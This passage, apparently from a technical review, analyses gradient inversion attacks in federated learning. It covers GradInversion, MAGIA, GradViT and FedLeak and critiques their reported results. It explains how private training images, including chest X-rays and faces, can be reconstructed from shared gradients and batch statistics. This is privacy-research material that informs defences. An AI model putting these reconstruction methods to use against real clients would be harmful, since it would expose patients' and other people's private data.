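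That figure comes from 240 images, so the attack identified about 67 of them. A random guess within the correct class would succeed only 2% of the time, because ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class. But the test assumes that the private photograph is among the candidates. It shows that an attacker with a collection of suspect images could often pick out the right one, which is easier than producing a clear picture without any candidates. Reconstructions at this batch size ranged from nearly complete to showing very little.

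The risk also varies between images. When Yin and colleagues built batches from the image with the largest gradient in each class, the identification rate nearly doubled for batches of 48. An image with a large gradient contributes more to the batch average, so averaging hides it less. The model tends to classify these images badly, often because they are unusual examples of their class. An average identification rate can therefore understate the risk for images of atypical people or objects.

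Some details were hard to recover in any case. A diver was missing from one reconstruction and a bird from another. Text and digits were visible but too blurred to read. Faces had eyes, noses and mouths, but in the wrong places. Yin and colleagues suggest that the network didn't learn how the parts of a face fit together because faces are rare in ImageNet and matter little for telling its classes apart. They warn that a network trained to recognise faces might behave differently, so these results give little assurance that private portraits used to train one would be safe.

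### What the ablation leaves open

Yin and colleagues also measured how the attack improved as they added its components. The table shows the results for batches of eight, including the remaining distance between the trial gradient and the client's:

| Components | Gradient distance | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise (starting point) | 8.625 | 9.96 | 1.351 |
| Gradient matching | 4.190 | 10.75 | 0.919 |
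| With total variation, pixel-size and statistics penalties | 3.206 | 12.06 | 0.655 |
| With consensus from simple averaging | 2.918 | 12.26 | 0.578 |
| With consensus after alignment | 2.685 | 12.93 | 0.484 |

The third row adds three penalties at once, and LPIPS falls from 0.919 to 0.655, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement comes from the statistics penalty. DeepInversion's experiments suggest that the statistics matter more than the two pixel penalties, though those experiments had no client gradient and measured something else. A GradInversion run with every component except the statistics penalty would show how much that penalty contributes, but the published tables don't include one.

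The gradient-distance column shows that the match improved with each added penalty, although adding other goals to an objective would normally make it worse. Gradient matching alone must therefore have stopped at a poor solution while better ones existed. The penalties help by steering the search towards natural-looking images, where the better solutions are.

Another complication is the network itself. The main results come from a ResNet-50 trained with MoCo V2, a self-supervised method in which a network learns from unlabelled images by matching altered copies of the same photograph. Yin and colleagues then trained only the last layer to classify ImageNet. With exact statistics and batches of eight, other networks leaked less:

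| Network | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, self-supervised | 12.93 | 0.484 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 11.77 | 0.584 |
| ResNet-18, standard training | 10.73 | 0.693 |

Switching from self-supervised to standard training worsened LPIPS by 0.100, about two-thirds as much as losing the exact statistics did. With a standard ResNet-18, the attack scored only slightly better than DeepInversion's unrelated images in the earlier comparison. Most federated projects that train a classifier from start to finish would resemble the second and third rows more than the first.

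Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the self-supervised network's stronger features, but that network classified only 71.0% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard ResNet-50 used for DeepInversion. The difference more likely arises because self-supervised training forces a network to tell individual photographs apart, so it keeps details that a classifier can discard. Lower accuracy may also contribute, because it produces larger gradients, and larger gradients leaked more in the tests of vulnerable images.

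### What correct labels contribute

GradInversion recovered every label correctly in the batch that Yin and colleagues used for their visual comparison, so their images don't show what happens when a label is wrong. The counting identity helps to explain why a mistake can be so damaging. Suppose the attacker assigns $n'_c$ images to class $c$ when the true count is $n_c$. To match the client's bias gradient, the trial batch needs a mean predicted probability of

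$$\bar p'_c = \bar p_c + \frac{n'_c - n_c}{B}$$

If the labels assumed for a batch of 16 omit one image of a class, the trial images must give that class a mean probability 0.0625 lower than the private images did to match the gradient. An untrained model with 200 classes gives each class a probability of only about 0.005, so the required probability would be negative and no set of trial images can match the gradient. The search can only reduce the mismatch by distorting the pixels, which can affect every image in the batch because they all contribute to the same average.

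An accurate model may be able to produce the required probability. The search can then match the gradient with an image that fits the wrong label, so the attacker gets no warning of the error.

Geng and colleagues tested the effect on batches of 16 ImageNet photographs by varying how often labels repeated. Every extra copy of a label gives GradInversion one wrong label. The table gives the PSNR in decibels for GradInversion and for their own label-counting attack:

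| Labels in the batch | GradInversion | Geng and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| All different | 19.96 | 20.03 |
| One label appears twice | 10.64 | 19.12 |
| One label appears three times | 5.23 | 18.26 |
| One label appears four times | 4.15 | 17.05 |
| Every label appears twice | 3.89 | 13.63 |
| Every label appears four times | 3.95 | 12.16 |

With two or more wrong labels, GradInversion scores lower than a uniform mid-grey image, which always scores at least 6 dB because no pixel is off by more than half the range. The two attacks score almost the same when all the labels differ, which suggests that the labels cause most of the gap when some repeat. Some of the gap may come from the penalties that Geng and colleagues use to keep pixel values within the valid range. These would limit the damage from a wrong label, but the experiment never gave their attack wrong labels.

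The last column shows that, even with nearly all labels correct, the PSNR falls from 20.03 to 13.63 dB when every label appears twice. Geng and colleagues found that images with the same label merged, so each reconstruction contained outlines from several photographs. An attacker who sees the gradients of one batch at several stages of training can reconstruct the images more accurately. When all the labels differed, matching three such gradients at once raised the PSNR from 20.03 to 23.49 dB. The attacker would lose this advantage if the client reshuffled its data between rounds.

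All of these tests used LeNet, which has no batch-normalisation layers. They therefore show how labels affect the reconstruction of full-size images from a small network, but not the effect of the batch statistics that helped GradInversion on ResNet-50.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Huang and colleagues compared known and searched labels on only one batch of CIFAR-10 images and gave no scores. They described the search as the worst case for an attacker, who could often do better by first recovering at least some labels from the last layer.

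Chen and Vikalo tested whether labels from their RLU attack improved the reconstructed images. They used batches of nine CIFAR-10 images and the gradient of an untrained 32-layer ResNet, and ran the search for 24,000 iterations. RLU's labels led to higher PSNR and lower LPIPS than a joint search for labels and images, but they displayed only the best batch. They also presented the joint search as Geiping and colleagues' method, although the original attack assumes that the labels are known. The result shows that recovering labels is better than searching for them, but not that RLU improves on the original attack. The gain of 6 to 7 dB reported for iLRG's labels is stronger evidence, though it also comes from small images.

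For full-size photographs and a deep network, the closest test of whether knowing the labels matters is the joint search for images and labels in GradInversion's comparison. Its reconstructions had an LPIPS of 1.319, barely better than the initial noise at 1.351. But that attack also used no image penalties, so its failure can't be attributed to unknown labels alone.

### MAGIA, an attack without label inference

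Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *MAGIA* that attacks shouldn't depend on label inference, because it requires a particular kind of last layer and loss function. MAGIA goes back to adjusting trial labels and trial images together. Its new idea is to compare the client's gradient with the average gradient of a random subset of the trial images, as well as with the average gradient of all of them. They hope this will separate the contributions of individual images.

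For a batch of $B$ images and subsets of $S$ images, the objective simplifies to

$$\frac{2}{BS}\left(\alpha\left\|\bar g(x') - g\right\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\left\|\bar g_S(x') - g\right\|^2\right) + \alpha_{\mathrm{TV}}\,\mathrm{TV}(x')$$

where $g$ is the client's gradient, $\bar g(x')$ is the average gradient of all the trial images, and $\bar g_S(x')$ is the average over the subset. The attack draws a new subset at each iteration. In the experiments $\alpha$ was 0.999, so the subset had very little weight.

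On small images, with batches of 40 and a LeNet, MAGIA had the highest PSNR of nine methods on all four datasets. On CIFAR-100 it reached 19.67 dB, compared with 16.82 for Geiping and colleagues' attack and 13.36 for GradInversion. A batch of 40 from 100 classes almost always contains repeated labels, which puts GradInversion's rule at a disadvantage. None of the other eight methods was a label-counting attack such as iLRG or RLU, so the comparison doesn't show whether correct counts would have produced better images than MAGIA's search.

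One of the four results is doubtful. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, the reported PSNR is 18.22 dB, but the reported pixel error of 0.23 corresponds to about 13 dB. A PSNR of 13 dB would put MAGIA roughly level with Geiping and colleagues' attack, which scored 12.59 dB.

The explanation for MAGIA's success is also questionable. Zhou and colleagues removed its two new components and measured the PSNR in decibels:

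| Version | FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 16.03 | 10.95 |
| Random subsets only | 14.96 | 10.67 |
| Coefficient only | 18.80 | 18.69 |
| Both | 19.17 | 19.67 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the coefficient $2/(BS)$, which Zhou and colleagues say makes the objective a provably tighter bound. But in their best configuration $S$ is constant, so the coefficient only multiplies the gradient mismatch by a fixed number. With a batch of 40, it divides the mismatch by at least 20 and leaves the total variation penalty unchanged. This gives smoothness far more weight in the attack, which is probably why the scores rise. Rescaling may also help the optimiser.

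The random subsets add less than 1 dB, and they lower the score slightly when used without the coefficient. This is expected because a single private image's gradient normally differs from the batch average. Even the true images would not satisfy the subset term, so giving it much weight would move the search away from them.

MAGIA shows that an attacker can sometimes get recognisable images from a large batch without inferring the labels first. Zhou and colleagues tested this only on LeNet and on images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, and they list high-resolution images and modern networks among the open problems.

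## What if the attacker lacks the private batch's statistics?

GradInversion reconstructed images best when the attacker knew the exact means and variances of the private batch. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (2021) points out that the server gets these only if clients report them every round, which not every federated system requires. A server may instead see running statistics after each round, see them only at the end of training, or see no statistics at all.

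Without the private batch's statistics, the attacker loses the targets for the penalty that steers the trial images towards the private ones. In training mode, these statistics also affect the client's gradient, so an attacker who normalises with other values computes the wrong gradient even for the right images. Suppose a channel has a batch mean of 0.80 and a stored mean of 0.50, with a variance of 0.25 in both cases. An activation of 1.30 becomes 1.0 under the batch's statistics and 1.6 under the stored ones, and the error carries through to every later layer.

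### Stored statistics instead of exact ones

Huang and colleagues tested how much these losses matter. In their more realistic setting, the client keeps its running statistics to itself during training and sends only gradients. It releases the final running mean and variance when training ends, so the attacker learns what is typical of the training data but not what was in any one batch. They compared three versions of Geiping and colleagues' attack:

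- BN-exact: the attacker knows the private batch's statistics and normalises the trial images with them.
- BN-proxy: the attacker normalises the trial images with the final running statistics, as if these belonged to the private batch.
- BN-infer: the attacker normalises the trial images with their own mean and variance, which change as the search adjusts the pixels. The running statistics serve only as targets in the penalty.

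With BN-proxy, even a perfect reconstruction would leave a gradient mismatch, so minimising the mismatch can lead the search away from the private images. BN-infer avoids this because it would compute the correct statistics from the private images once it found them. Its penalty still biases the search slightly, since a single batch rarely has exactly average statistics.

On a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images, BN-proxy gave poor reconstructions. BN-infer did much better but lost some details that BN-exact recovered. On an ImageNet photograph, BN-infer failed to produce a recognisable image and BN-proxy also did badly. Huang and colleagues had chosen the photograph that their attack reconstructed best, and they showed the best of five runs, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the failure, although the result comes from only one photograph.

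The appendix gives average scores for 50 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18, with the labels known to the attacker. The table shows LPIPS:

| Batch size | Average, exact statistics | Average, unknown statistics | Best image, exact statistics | Best image, unknown statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

Hiding the statistics made little difference to how well the average image was reconstructed in batches of 32. The gap of 0.03 is much smaller than the standard deviation across images, about 0.1. The best reconstruction worsened more, so for small images, hiding the statistics may mainly protect those that would otherwise leak most.

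The appendix figures for the attack with exact statistics are doubtful at batch size 16. The paper's main results list an average of 0.45 for what should be the same attack, which would halve the gap to 0.04. The appendix row also repeats the scores for batch size 32 in six defended settings, which suggests a copying error.

Results for full-size photographs are less consistent. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* describes stored statistics as about as helpful to GradInversion as exact ones. Yin and colleagues' own scores for the attack are clearly worse with stored statistics, though its LPIPS was still better than that of earlier attacks. Without exact statistics, GradInversion may have worked better than BN-infer because it coordinated eight searches and targeted a self-supervised network that leaked more than a standard one.

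### Running statistics after several local batches

A server that receives running statistics every round knows more than Huang and colleagues' attacker, but a client may have processed many batches since the last broadcast. If $\mu_0$ is the mean that the server sent and $\mu^{(\tau)}$ is the mean of the client's batch at step $\tau$, the value returned after $m$ steps is

$$\mu_m = (1-\rho)^m\mu_0 + \rho\sum_{\tau=1}^{m}(1-\rho)^{m-\tau}\mu^{(\tau)}$$

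After two steps with a momentum of 0.1, the client's running mean is 81% the server's old value, 9% the first batch's mean and 10% the second's. The server can subtract its old value's share, but it can't separate the two batch means. After 128 steps, the old value contributes almost nothing, and the last 22 batches account for 90% of the result. The client's weights also change between steps, so each batch mean comes from a slightly different network.

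Hatamizadeh and colleagues designed an attack for this situation. They argued that earlier attacks had assumed fixed normalisation statistics, whereas real clients update them with every batch. Their attack imitates the client's training:

1. Load the server's current weights and the client's weight changes into a copy of the network.
2. Use the momentum rule to estimate how the running statistics changed during local training.
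3. Adjust the trial images to match the client's weight changes and the running statistics it returned, with the usual penalties for noise and extreme pixel values.

The attack searches for the labels along with the pixels. It starts from a typical image instead of random noise. For chest X-rays, the starting image was the average of many X-rays from a separate public dataset.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested the attack on clients training a ResNet-18 to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The network had already learned from ImageNet, and each client made one pass through its images per round, for 100 rounds. They repeated the experiment with colour photographs of the retina. To decide whether a client leaked data, they checked whether the reconstruction had a higher SSIM with a training image than the starting image did:

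| Training images | Batch size | Local steps per round | Closer than the starting image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 8 | 4 or 8 | 2 or 1 | No |
| 32 | 4 or 8 | 8 or 4 | No |
| 128 | 4 or 8 | 32 or 16 | No |
| 512 | 4 or 8 | 128 or 64 | No |

These results are averages, and a few reconstructions from the larger clients scored above the starting image. But Hatamizadeh and colleagues inspected those reconstructions and found nothing that identified a training image.

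The reconstruction has to be compared with the starting image because chest X-rays look so alike. In one example, the starting image was an average X-ray that already had an SSIM of 0.37 with the patient's image. Raising the SSIM to about 0.5 would be a 35% improvement, but even at that level the reconstruction wasn't recognisable. A positive result on this test therefore isn't enough to prove a leak.

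The client with eight images in a single batch took one local step, like the one-image client, but didn't leak. Averaging eight images was therefore enough to defeat this attack without extra steps. In another test, Hatamizadeh and colleagues tracked the reconstruction of one X-ray as they added others to the client's data. The reconstruction got worse both when the added images enlarged the batch and when the batch size stayed at one and the client took more steps.

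They attribute the damage from extra steps to increasingly inaccurate estimates of the normalisation statistics. This is plausible, but extra steps also turn the client's update into a sum of gradients taken at different weights. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

For the one-image client, the reconstruction's quality depended partly on the starting image. Without the average X-ray, the result lacked coherent anatomy, and starting from an average retina photograph made it worse. Valadi and colleagues object that such a prior doesn't easily transfer to natural images, which have no common layout. The attack still recovered something specific to the patient, because when Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared the reconstruction with nearly 3,000 training and validation images, the closest match was the correct X-ray.

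Reconstructions from later training rounds looked more like real X-rays, but for the clients with more than one image, they didn't match any patient's image in the training set. A convincing medical image can come from what the network has learned about X-rays in general, so realism alone is poor evidence of a privacy breach.

### Recovering exact statistics after one local step

Hatamizadeh and colleagues used the returned running statistics as the penalty's targets. After one step with a momentum of 0.1, those statistics give 90% weight to the values the server previously broadcast. Valadi and colleagues instead used the exact batch statistics, which the server can calculate by undoing the momentum update.

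In the earlier example, the server sent a mean of 0.50, received 0.53 and worked out a batch mean of 0.80. An attack that uses 0.53 as its target penalises the true images by 0.27 in this channel but does not penalise trial images with a mean of 0.53. Using 0.80 as the target avoids this error and requires no extra access.

The variance needs one more correction:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{batch}} = \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{new}}-(1-\rho)\sigma^2_{\text{old}}}{\rho}$$

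Here $n$ is the number of activations in the channel across all images and positions. The first fraction converts the unbiased variance to the biased one, and the second undoes the momentum update.

Suppose the stored variance rises from 0.40 to 0.42. Undoing the momentum update gives 0.60. For 16 images with 4 by 4 feature maps, $n$ is 256 and the corrected variance is 0.598. The correction matters more when a channel has few activations. With one image and a 2 by 2 map, the correction would reduce the variance from 0.60 to 0.45.

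An attacker who assumes the wrong momentum gets the wrong statistics. If the client in the example had used a momentum of 0.01, its batch mean would have been 3.5 instead of 0.80. Servers often know the momentum because they distribute the training configuration. The attack also requires the client to take only one local step, which is much more restrictive because it excludes most FedAvg clients.

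Valadi and colleagues compared three sets of targets on a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images. They used a pre-activation ResNet-18, a version of the network that applies batch normalisation before each convolution:

| Targets for the penalty | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Exact batch statistics, recovered from running statistics | 0.054 |
| Statistics from other data | 0.040 |
| Running statistics as returned | 0.030 |

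All three SSIM scores are very low, but Valadi and colleagues judged by eye that the attack recovered meaningful content. On a version of the network that normalises after each convolution, the attack scored 0.041 with exact statistics, higher than two of the scores in the table, yet the images had no recognisable content. SSIM is therefore unreliable here too.

The three methods ranked in the same order on both networks, which is some evidence that exact statistics help. But each setting had only one target, chosen because it was vulnerable, so the experiment can't show how large the benefit would be for a typical batch. The experiment used the recovered statistics only as a penalty. Valadi and colleagues suggest that an attack could enforce them as strict constraints, but they didn't test this.

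### Statistics from other data

An attacker who receives no running statistics can still estimate a batch's statistics inside the network. Valadi and colleagues passed batches of other images through the client's model, recorded the mean and variance at each normalisation layer, and used these as the penalty's targets.

This method also works on networks that use layer normalisation, which normalises each image separately and keeps no running statistics. For these networks, the attack compares one mean and one variance per layer instead of per channel. These targets are less detailed, but the client doesn't have to send them.

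The score of 0.040 probably overstates how well this would work in practice. Valadi and colleagues tried several batches of other images and kept the one that gave the best reconstruction. They measured quality mainly by SSIM, which requires the private images for comparison. A real attacker would need another criterion, such as the smallest remaining gradient mismatch, and might choose a worse batch. Since reconstruction with the running statistics scored only 0.010 lower, this selection could account for the whole difference.

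### Borrowing another network's statistics

Some networks have no batch normalisation. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) notes that designers may leave it out for privacy or because it doesn't suit the task. Vision transformers are an important example. They divide an image into patches, turn each patch into a vector, and use attention to exchange information between patches. GradInversion recovered little from a vision transformer, with an LPIPS of 0.708 for a batch of eight ImageNet photographs.

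*GradViT* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by using two networks. It computes the trial gradient with the client's transformer, and it also passes the trial images through a separate convolutional network, a self-supervised ResNet-50. The ResNet's stored statistics provide the targets for DeepInversion's penalty. These statistics reflect natural images in general and contain nothing from the client, so all the private information must come from the transformer's gradient.

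GradViT recovers the labels with GradInversion's rule and combines several searches into a consensus image. A search can recover the right patches in the wrong places, a problem specific to transformers. GradViT therefore penalises abrupt colour changes across patch borders, since neighbouring patches in a photograph usually join smoothly.

The timing of the borrowed statistics turned out to be crucial. Hatamizadeh and colleagues added the components one at a time for a batch of eight photographs. Every version included the usual penalties on total variation and pixel size:

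| Components | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching and consensus | 11.43 | 0.498 |
| With borrowed statistics from the start | 11.29 | 0.504 |
| With borrowed statistics from halfway | 13.40 | 0.412 |
| With the patch-border penalty as well | 15.52 | 0.295 |

Using the statistics from the start slightly worsened both scores. Early in the search, the gradient mismatch is very sensitive to changes in the pixels, and trying to match the gradients and the statistics at once led to poor solutions. GradViT therefore runs its first 60,000 iterations without the borrowed statistics, then adds them and halves the weight of the gradient term for another 60,000. Because both changes happen together, the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

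GradViT's final scores on the transformer are better than GradInversion's on a ResNet-50 with exact batch statistics, which were a PSNR of 12.93 dB and an LPIPS of 0.484. One caption gives GradViT's LPIPS on the transformer as 0.454, but the results table lists that score for a ResNet-50; either figure would be better than GradInversion's. On a ResNet-50, GradViT had a better LPIPS than GradInversion but a lower PSNR, 11.64 dB. A better search can apparently make up for some of the missing private statistics, although GradViT also ran for six times as many iterations.

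The transformer's attention layers leaked more than its other main components, the small fully connected networks that process each patch. Matching only the attention gradients gave an LPIPS of 0.408, compared with 0.568 for matching only the fully connected networks' gradients. Hatamizadeh and colleagues call recovery from attention gradients "near-perfect", which is too generous given that the full attack scored much better, at 0.295. Later layers also mattered more than early ones. Leaving out the gradients of the last four of twelve layers raised LPIPS to 0.598, while leaving out the first four raised it only to 0.412.

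Valadi and colleagues object that GradViT's borrowed statistics rely on knowledge of the client's type of data, which a server may not have. Their conclusions exclude attacks that use such learned priors. The objection is partly valid for the ImageNet tests, because the private photographs and the borrowed network's training data both came from ImageNet. It is weaker for everyday images, because anyone can download a network trained on ImageNet.

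A test on faces is more informative, since ImageNet contains relatively few. Hatamizadeh and colleagues used the same borrowed network to attack a transformer trained for face recognition, with images of 112 by 112 pixels, then searched among 15,000 people for the closest match to each reconstruction. The match was correct for all four images in a batch of four and for six in a batch of eight. Refining the faces with an image generator raised the second result to seven. They ran the test only once for each batch size, but random guessing would almost never identify anyone.

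These results support Yin and colleagues' warning that a network trained to recognise faces might leak more than one trained on ImageNet, although the change from a convolutional network to a transformer may also have contributed. Hatamizadeh and colleagues didn't test GradViT on medical scans, where statistics learned from everyday photographs might be much less useful.

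## Which models and training settings can be attacked in practice?

Valadi and colleagues ran one kind of attack against many networks to see which of them leak, whereas most attack papers demonstrate an attack on a network where it works. They favoured the attacker by giving it the labels, having the client take one local step without dropout (which randomly switches off parts of a network during training), and tuning the attack separately for each model. They began with a single image per batch, except in one test on ResNet-18.

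### Two residual networks that differ in one detail

Valadi and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-18 with the same depth, width and capacity. The pre-activation version normalises before each convolution, and the original post-activation version normalises after it. Both add each block's input to its output, but only the post-activation version applies another ReLU to the sum. Without that ReLU, the skip connections in the pre-activation version carry the input forward unchanged.

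In the tests of recovered batch statistics, the client was in training mode, and only the pre-activation network leaked meaningful content. The post-activation network also leaked when the client computed its gradient in inference mode. Yin and colleagues' weak scores on a standard ResNet-18, a post-activation network, are consistent with the training-mode result.

### Why training mode obstructs the attack

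Suppose a channel has two activations, 1 and 3. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so training mode turns them into −1 and 1. Activations of 10 and 30 also become −1 and 1, so the layers that follow receive the same values in both cases. In inference mode, with a stored mean of 2 and standard deviation of 1, the first pair becomes −1 and 1 but the second becomes 8 and 28.

Training mode also complicates the gradient. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss at the layer's output $i$, and $\hat x_i$ for the normalised activation. In inference mode, the gradient at the layer's input is

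$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{stored}}+\epsilon}}\; g_i$$

The server knows the factor in front, and it is the same for every image. In training mode, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\left(g_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_j g_j - \hat x_i\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_j g_j\hat x_j\right)$$

This depends on the private activations and their variance, and links every position and image in the channel to all the others. A trial image with the wrong activations therefore distorts the gradient at every normalisation layer. Valadi and colleagues conclude that normalisation hinders inversion when it depends on the private input and helps the attacker when it is a fixed linear rule.

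Batch normalisation can therefore help or hinder an attack. In training mode, it hides each channel's mean and scale from later layers, but the server can recover both from the running statistics. In the example, an attacker who learns that the mean was 20 and the standard deviation 10 can rule out activations of 1 and 3.

### Modern classifiers and object detectors

Valadi and colleagues then attacked five modern ImageNet classifiers on 224 by 224 pixel images. Swin-T and SwinV2-T are transformers that apply attention within small windows, ViT-B/16 is a standard vision transformer, ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network, and MaxViT-T combines convolution with attention. The researchers also attacked three object detectors, which locate and label several objects in one image, on everyday scenes from the COCO dataset.

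| Network | Batch | Client's mode | Recognisable content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pre-activation | 16 | Training | Yes |
| ResNet-18, post-activation | 16 | Training | No |
| ResNet-18, post-activation | 16 | Inference | Yes |
| Swin-T | 1 | Training | Partly |
| Swin-T | 2 | Training | No |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T, ViT-B/16 | 1 | Training | No |
| YOLOv8-nano (detector) | 1 | Training | No |
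| YOLOv8-nano (detector) | 1 | Inference | Faintly |
| RetinaNet, DETR (detectors) | 1 | Either | No |

Adding a second image reduced Swin-T's SSIM from 0.387 to 0.108 and left almost pure noise. SwinV2-T resisted the attack even with one image. It normalises after each sub-block instead of before it, much like the post-activation ResNet. But it also differs from Swin-T in other ways, and ViT-B/16 resisted although it normalises before each sub-block, so the position of the normalisation can't fully explain the results. Whether the normalisation depends on the input can't fully explain them either, because Swin-T leaked although layer normalisation uses the current image, and RetinaNet resisted even with fixed batch normalisation.

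Image size also affects whether an attack works. ImageNet classifiers shrink images sharply in their first layers, and researchers usually reduce this shrinking so that the networks work on CIFAR-10's smaller images. With that change, images could be fully reconstructed from Swin-T and SwinV2-T, while the other three classifiers remained resistant. A successful attack on the small-image version of a network is therefore poor evidence that the full-size version can be attacked.

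The YOLOv8-nano result depended on numerical precision. The gradient mismatch varied by only about one part in ten billion between random noise and the private image. The attack produced a uniform image in single precision and found faint structure in double precision. Valadi and colleagues call inference mode unrealistic for this detector, but it is normal for some others, such as RetinaNet and DETR, which developers usually fine-tune with frozen batch normalisation. A client that fine-tuned a post-activation ResNet in the same way might be exposed.

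### Missing information or a failed search?

An attack can fail because the gradient lacks the necessary information or because the search doesn't find the image. Valadi and colleagues designed a test to help distinguish these causes. At regular points on a straight line from random noise to the private image, they compare how much a step towards the image reduces the gradient mismatch with how much ten random steps of the same length do. The score is the share of comparisons in which the best random step reduced the mismatch more. A score near 0 means that reducing the mismatch leads the search towards the image, and a score near 1 means that the mismatch gives the search almost no guidance.

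In training mode, the three detectors scored between 0.88 and 0.97, which is consistent with the failure of the attacks on them. In inference mode, YOLOv8-nano scored 0.00, RetinaNet 0.68 and DETR 0.91. But the attack also failed on the CIFAR-10 versions of ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, even though they scored only 0.09 and 0.01.

Valadi and colleagues suggest that, for those two networks, many different images match the gradient about equally well. As evidence, they report that when they started the attack from the private image with varying amounts of noise added, the result was only as good as the starting point. The same would happen if the search got stuck near where it started, so this experiment doesn't rule out a poor search. The straight-line test can't explain the full-size ImageNet results either, because at that size it gave 0 for every model, including those on which the attack failed.

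The comparison also used only one target per setting. The ImageNet target was the one of five candidates that leaked most from Swin-T, so another image might have leaked more from another network. The conclusions exclude attacks with learned image priors, such as GradViT, and may not apply to medical imaging, where small networks, low-resolution images and pre-activation designs are common. Five of the seven authors work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated-learning software and so has an interest in a reassuring answer, although the attack code is public.

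### What the 2025 reviews measured

Du and colleagues (2025) tested how much the client's training set-up affects the attack. With four CIFAR-10 images, gradient matching with total variation gave an LPIPS of 0.019 after one local step, 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. Knowing the client's minibatch size hardly helped the attacker. After ten minibatches, LPIPS was 0.143 with this knowledge and 0.145 without it.

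They treat any image with an LPIPS above 0.1 as completely unrecognisable. This seems too strict, since GradInversion's ImageNet reconstructions showed recognisable objects at 0.484. However, scores for such different image sizes are only roughly comparable. The steady decline with more steps is better evidence than the cut-off.

Du and colleagues also ran four attacks on a ResNet-18, with batches of 1 to 100 images and resolutions from 32 by 32 to 512 by 512 pixels. The attacks worked well only at resolutions below about 64 by 64 pixels and with batches of fewer than about 30 images. The review offers a proof that a batch with more pixel values than the network has weights always has the same gradient as some other batch. ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, so this limit applies only to batches of at least 78 full-size photographs and can't explain the failures on smaller batches.

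Judging the attacks by overall similarity could also overstate what leaked. In photographs of clocks, the attacks recovered the outline but not the time, and in pictures containing numbers or text they recovered only the background. Attacks that relied on an image generator did worse when the private images differed in style from the generator's training data. In tests of nine networks trained with FedAvg, the attacks worked only early in training.

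Valadi and colleagues describe two other reviews from 2025. Carletti and colleagues classify attacks by the assumptions each makes about the attacker, and *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* compares the main families of attacks experimentally. According to Valadi and colleagues, all three reviews conclude that gradient inversion is far more limited under realistic conditions than the early demonstrations implied. But the reviews cover only the attacks that existed at the time, and a better search method could change the results.

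### FedLeak, a direct challenge

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, argue that the attack's search is the main problem. They ran iDLG on single images and a small fully connected network, and it stopped at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2. When they added noise to the private images, shifting every value by 6% of the full range, the gradient distance was still below 0.1. The attack's noisy output was therefore a failure of the search rather than an alternative solution with the same gradient.

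Their attack, FedLeak, assumes an honest-but-curious server with no batch-normalisation statistics and no image generator. It infers the labels from the last layer and changes the search in two ways. First, it matches only the half of the gradient entries with the largest magnitudes. Second, it looks a short step $\phi$ ahead before each update and blends the two directions:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\nabla D(x') + \lambda\,\nabla D(x'+\phi)$$

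Here $D$ is the mismatch and $\lambda$ sets how the two directions are blended. If they oppose each other, the step would have overshot, and blending shortens it.

Fan and colleagues based their test conditions on a survey of real projects. Among 47 medical federated-learning studies, 35 used convolutional networks and four used transformers. Typical batches had 16 to 64 images, and clients usually took either one local step or one pass through their data. The table shows FedLeak's PSNR in decibels for a pre-trained ten-layer ResNet and one local step:

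| Images | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 20.07 | 19.07 | 19.01 |
| Skin lesions | 23.35 | 22.47 | 22.16 |
| Lung and colon tissue | 18.40 | 17.73 | 16.06 |

More local steps made the attack less accurate. With batches of 16 tissue images, PSNR fell from 18.40 dB after one step to 13.55 dB after 12 steps, about one pass through a client's data. At 12 steps, three volunteers judged that 20.4% of the reconstructions strongly resembled the originals in content. This measure is generous because Fan and colleagues compared each original with the most similar reconstruction. A resemblance between two tissue samples also isn't enough to identify a patient.

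The explanation of how FedLeak works is also less well supported than its main results. Matching half the gradient entries reportedly gave 21.33 dB on CIFAR-10, compared with 15.06 dB for matching all of them. But five of the six scores in the table containing these figures also appear, in the same order, in the table for blending strength, so at least one of the tables must be wrong.

Even so, FedLeak is hard to reconcile with the pessimistic results. Valadi and colleagues, who don't discuss FedLeak, mostly failed to recover even one image. The client's batch-normalisation mode may explain the difference, but it isn't among the eight factors that Fan and colleagues list as affecting an attack. If their clients computed gradients in inference mode, their ResNet results would agree with those on the post-activation ResNet-18.

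That explanation can't cover vision transformers, which have no batch normalisation. FedLeak reached 15.64 dB on a transformer with batches of 32 tissue images, while the other attack failed on ViT-B/16 with one photograph. The images may explain some of the difference. At 15.64 dB a typical pixel is off by 17% of the full range, and tissue samples have similar colours, so a blurred reconstruction could score fairly well. The search method may explain the rest. Running FedLeak on the resistant networks, with the client's mode stated, would largely settle the question. Until then, the failures on modern networks are good evidence about the attack Valadi and colleagues used, but they don't establish a limit on what the gradients contain.

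### Exact recovery through a fully connected first layer

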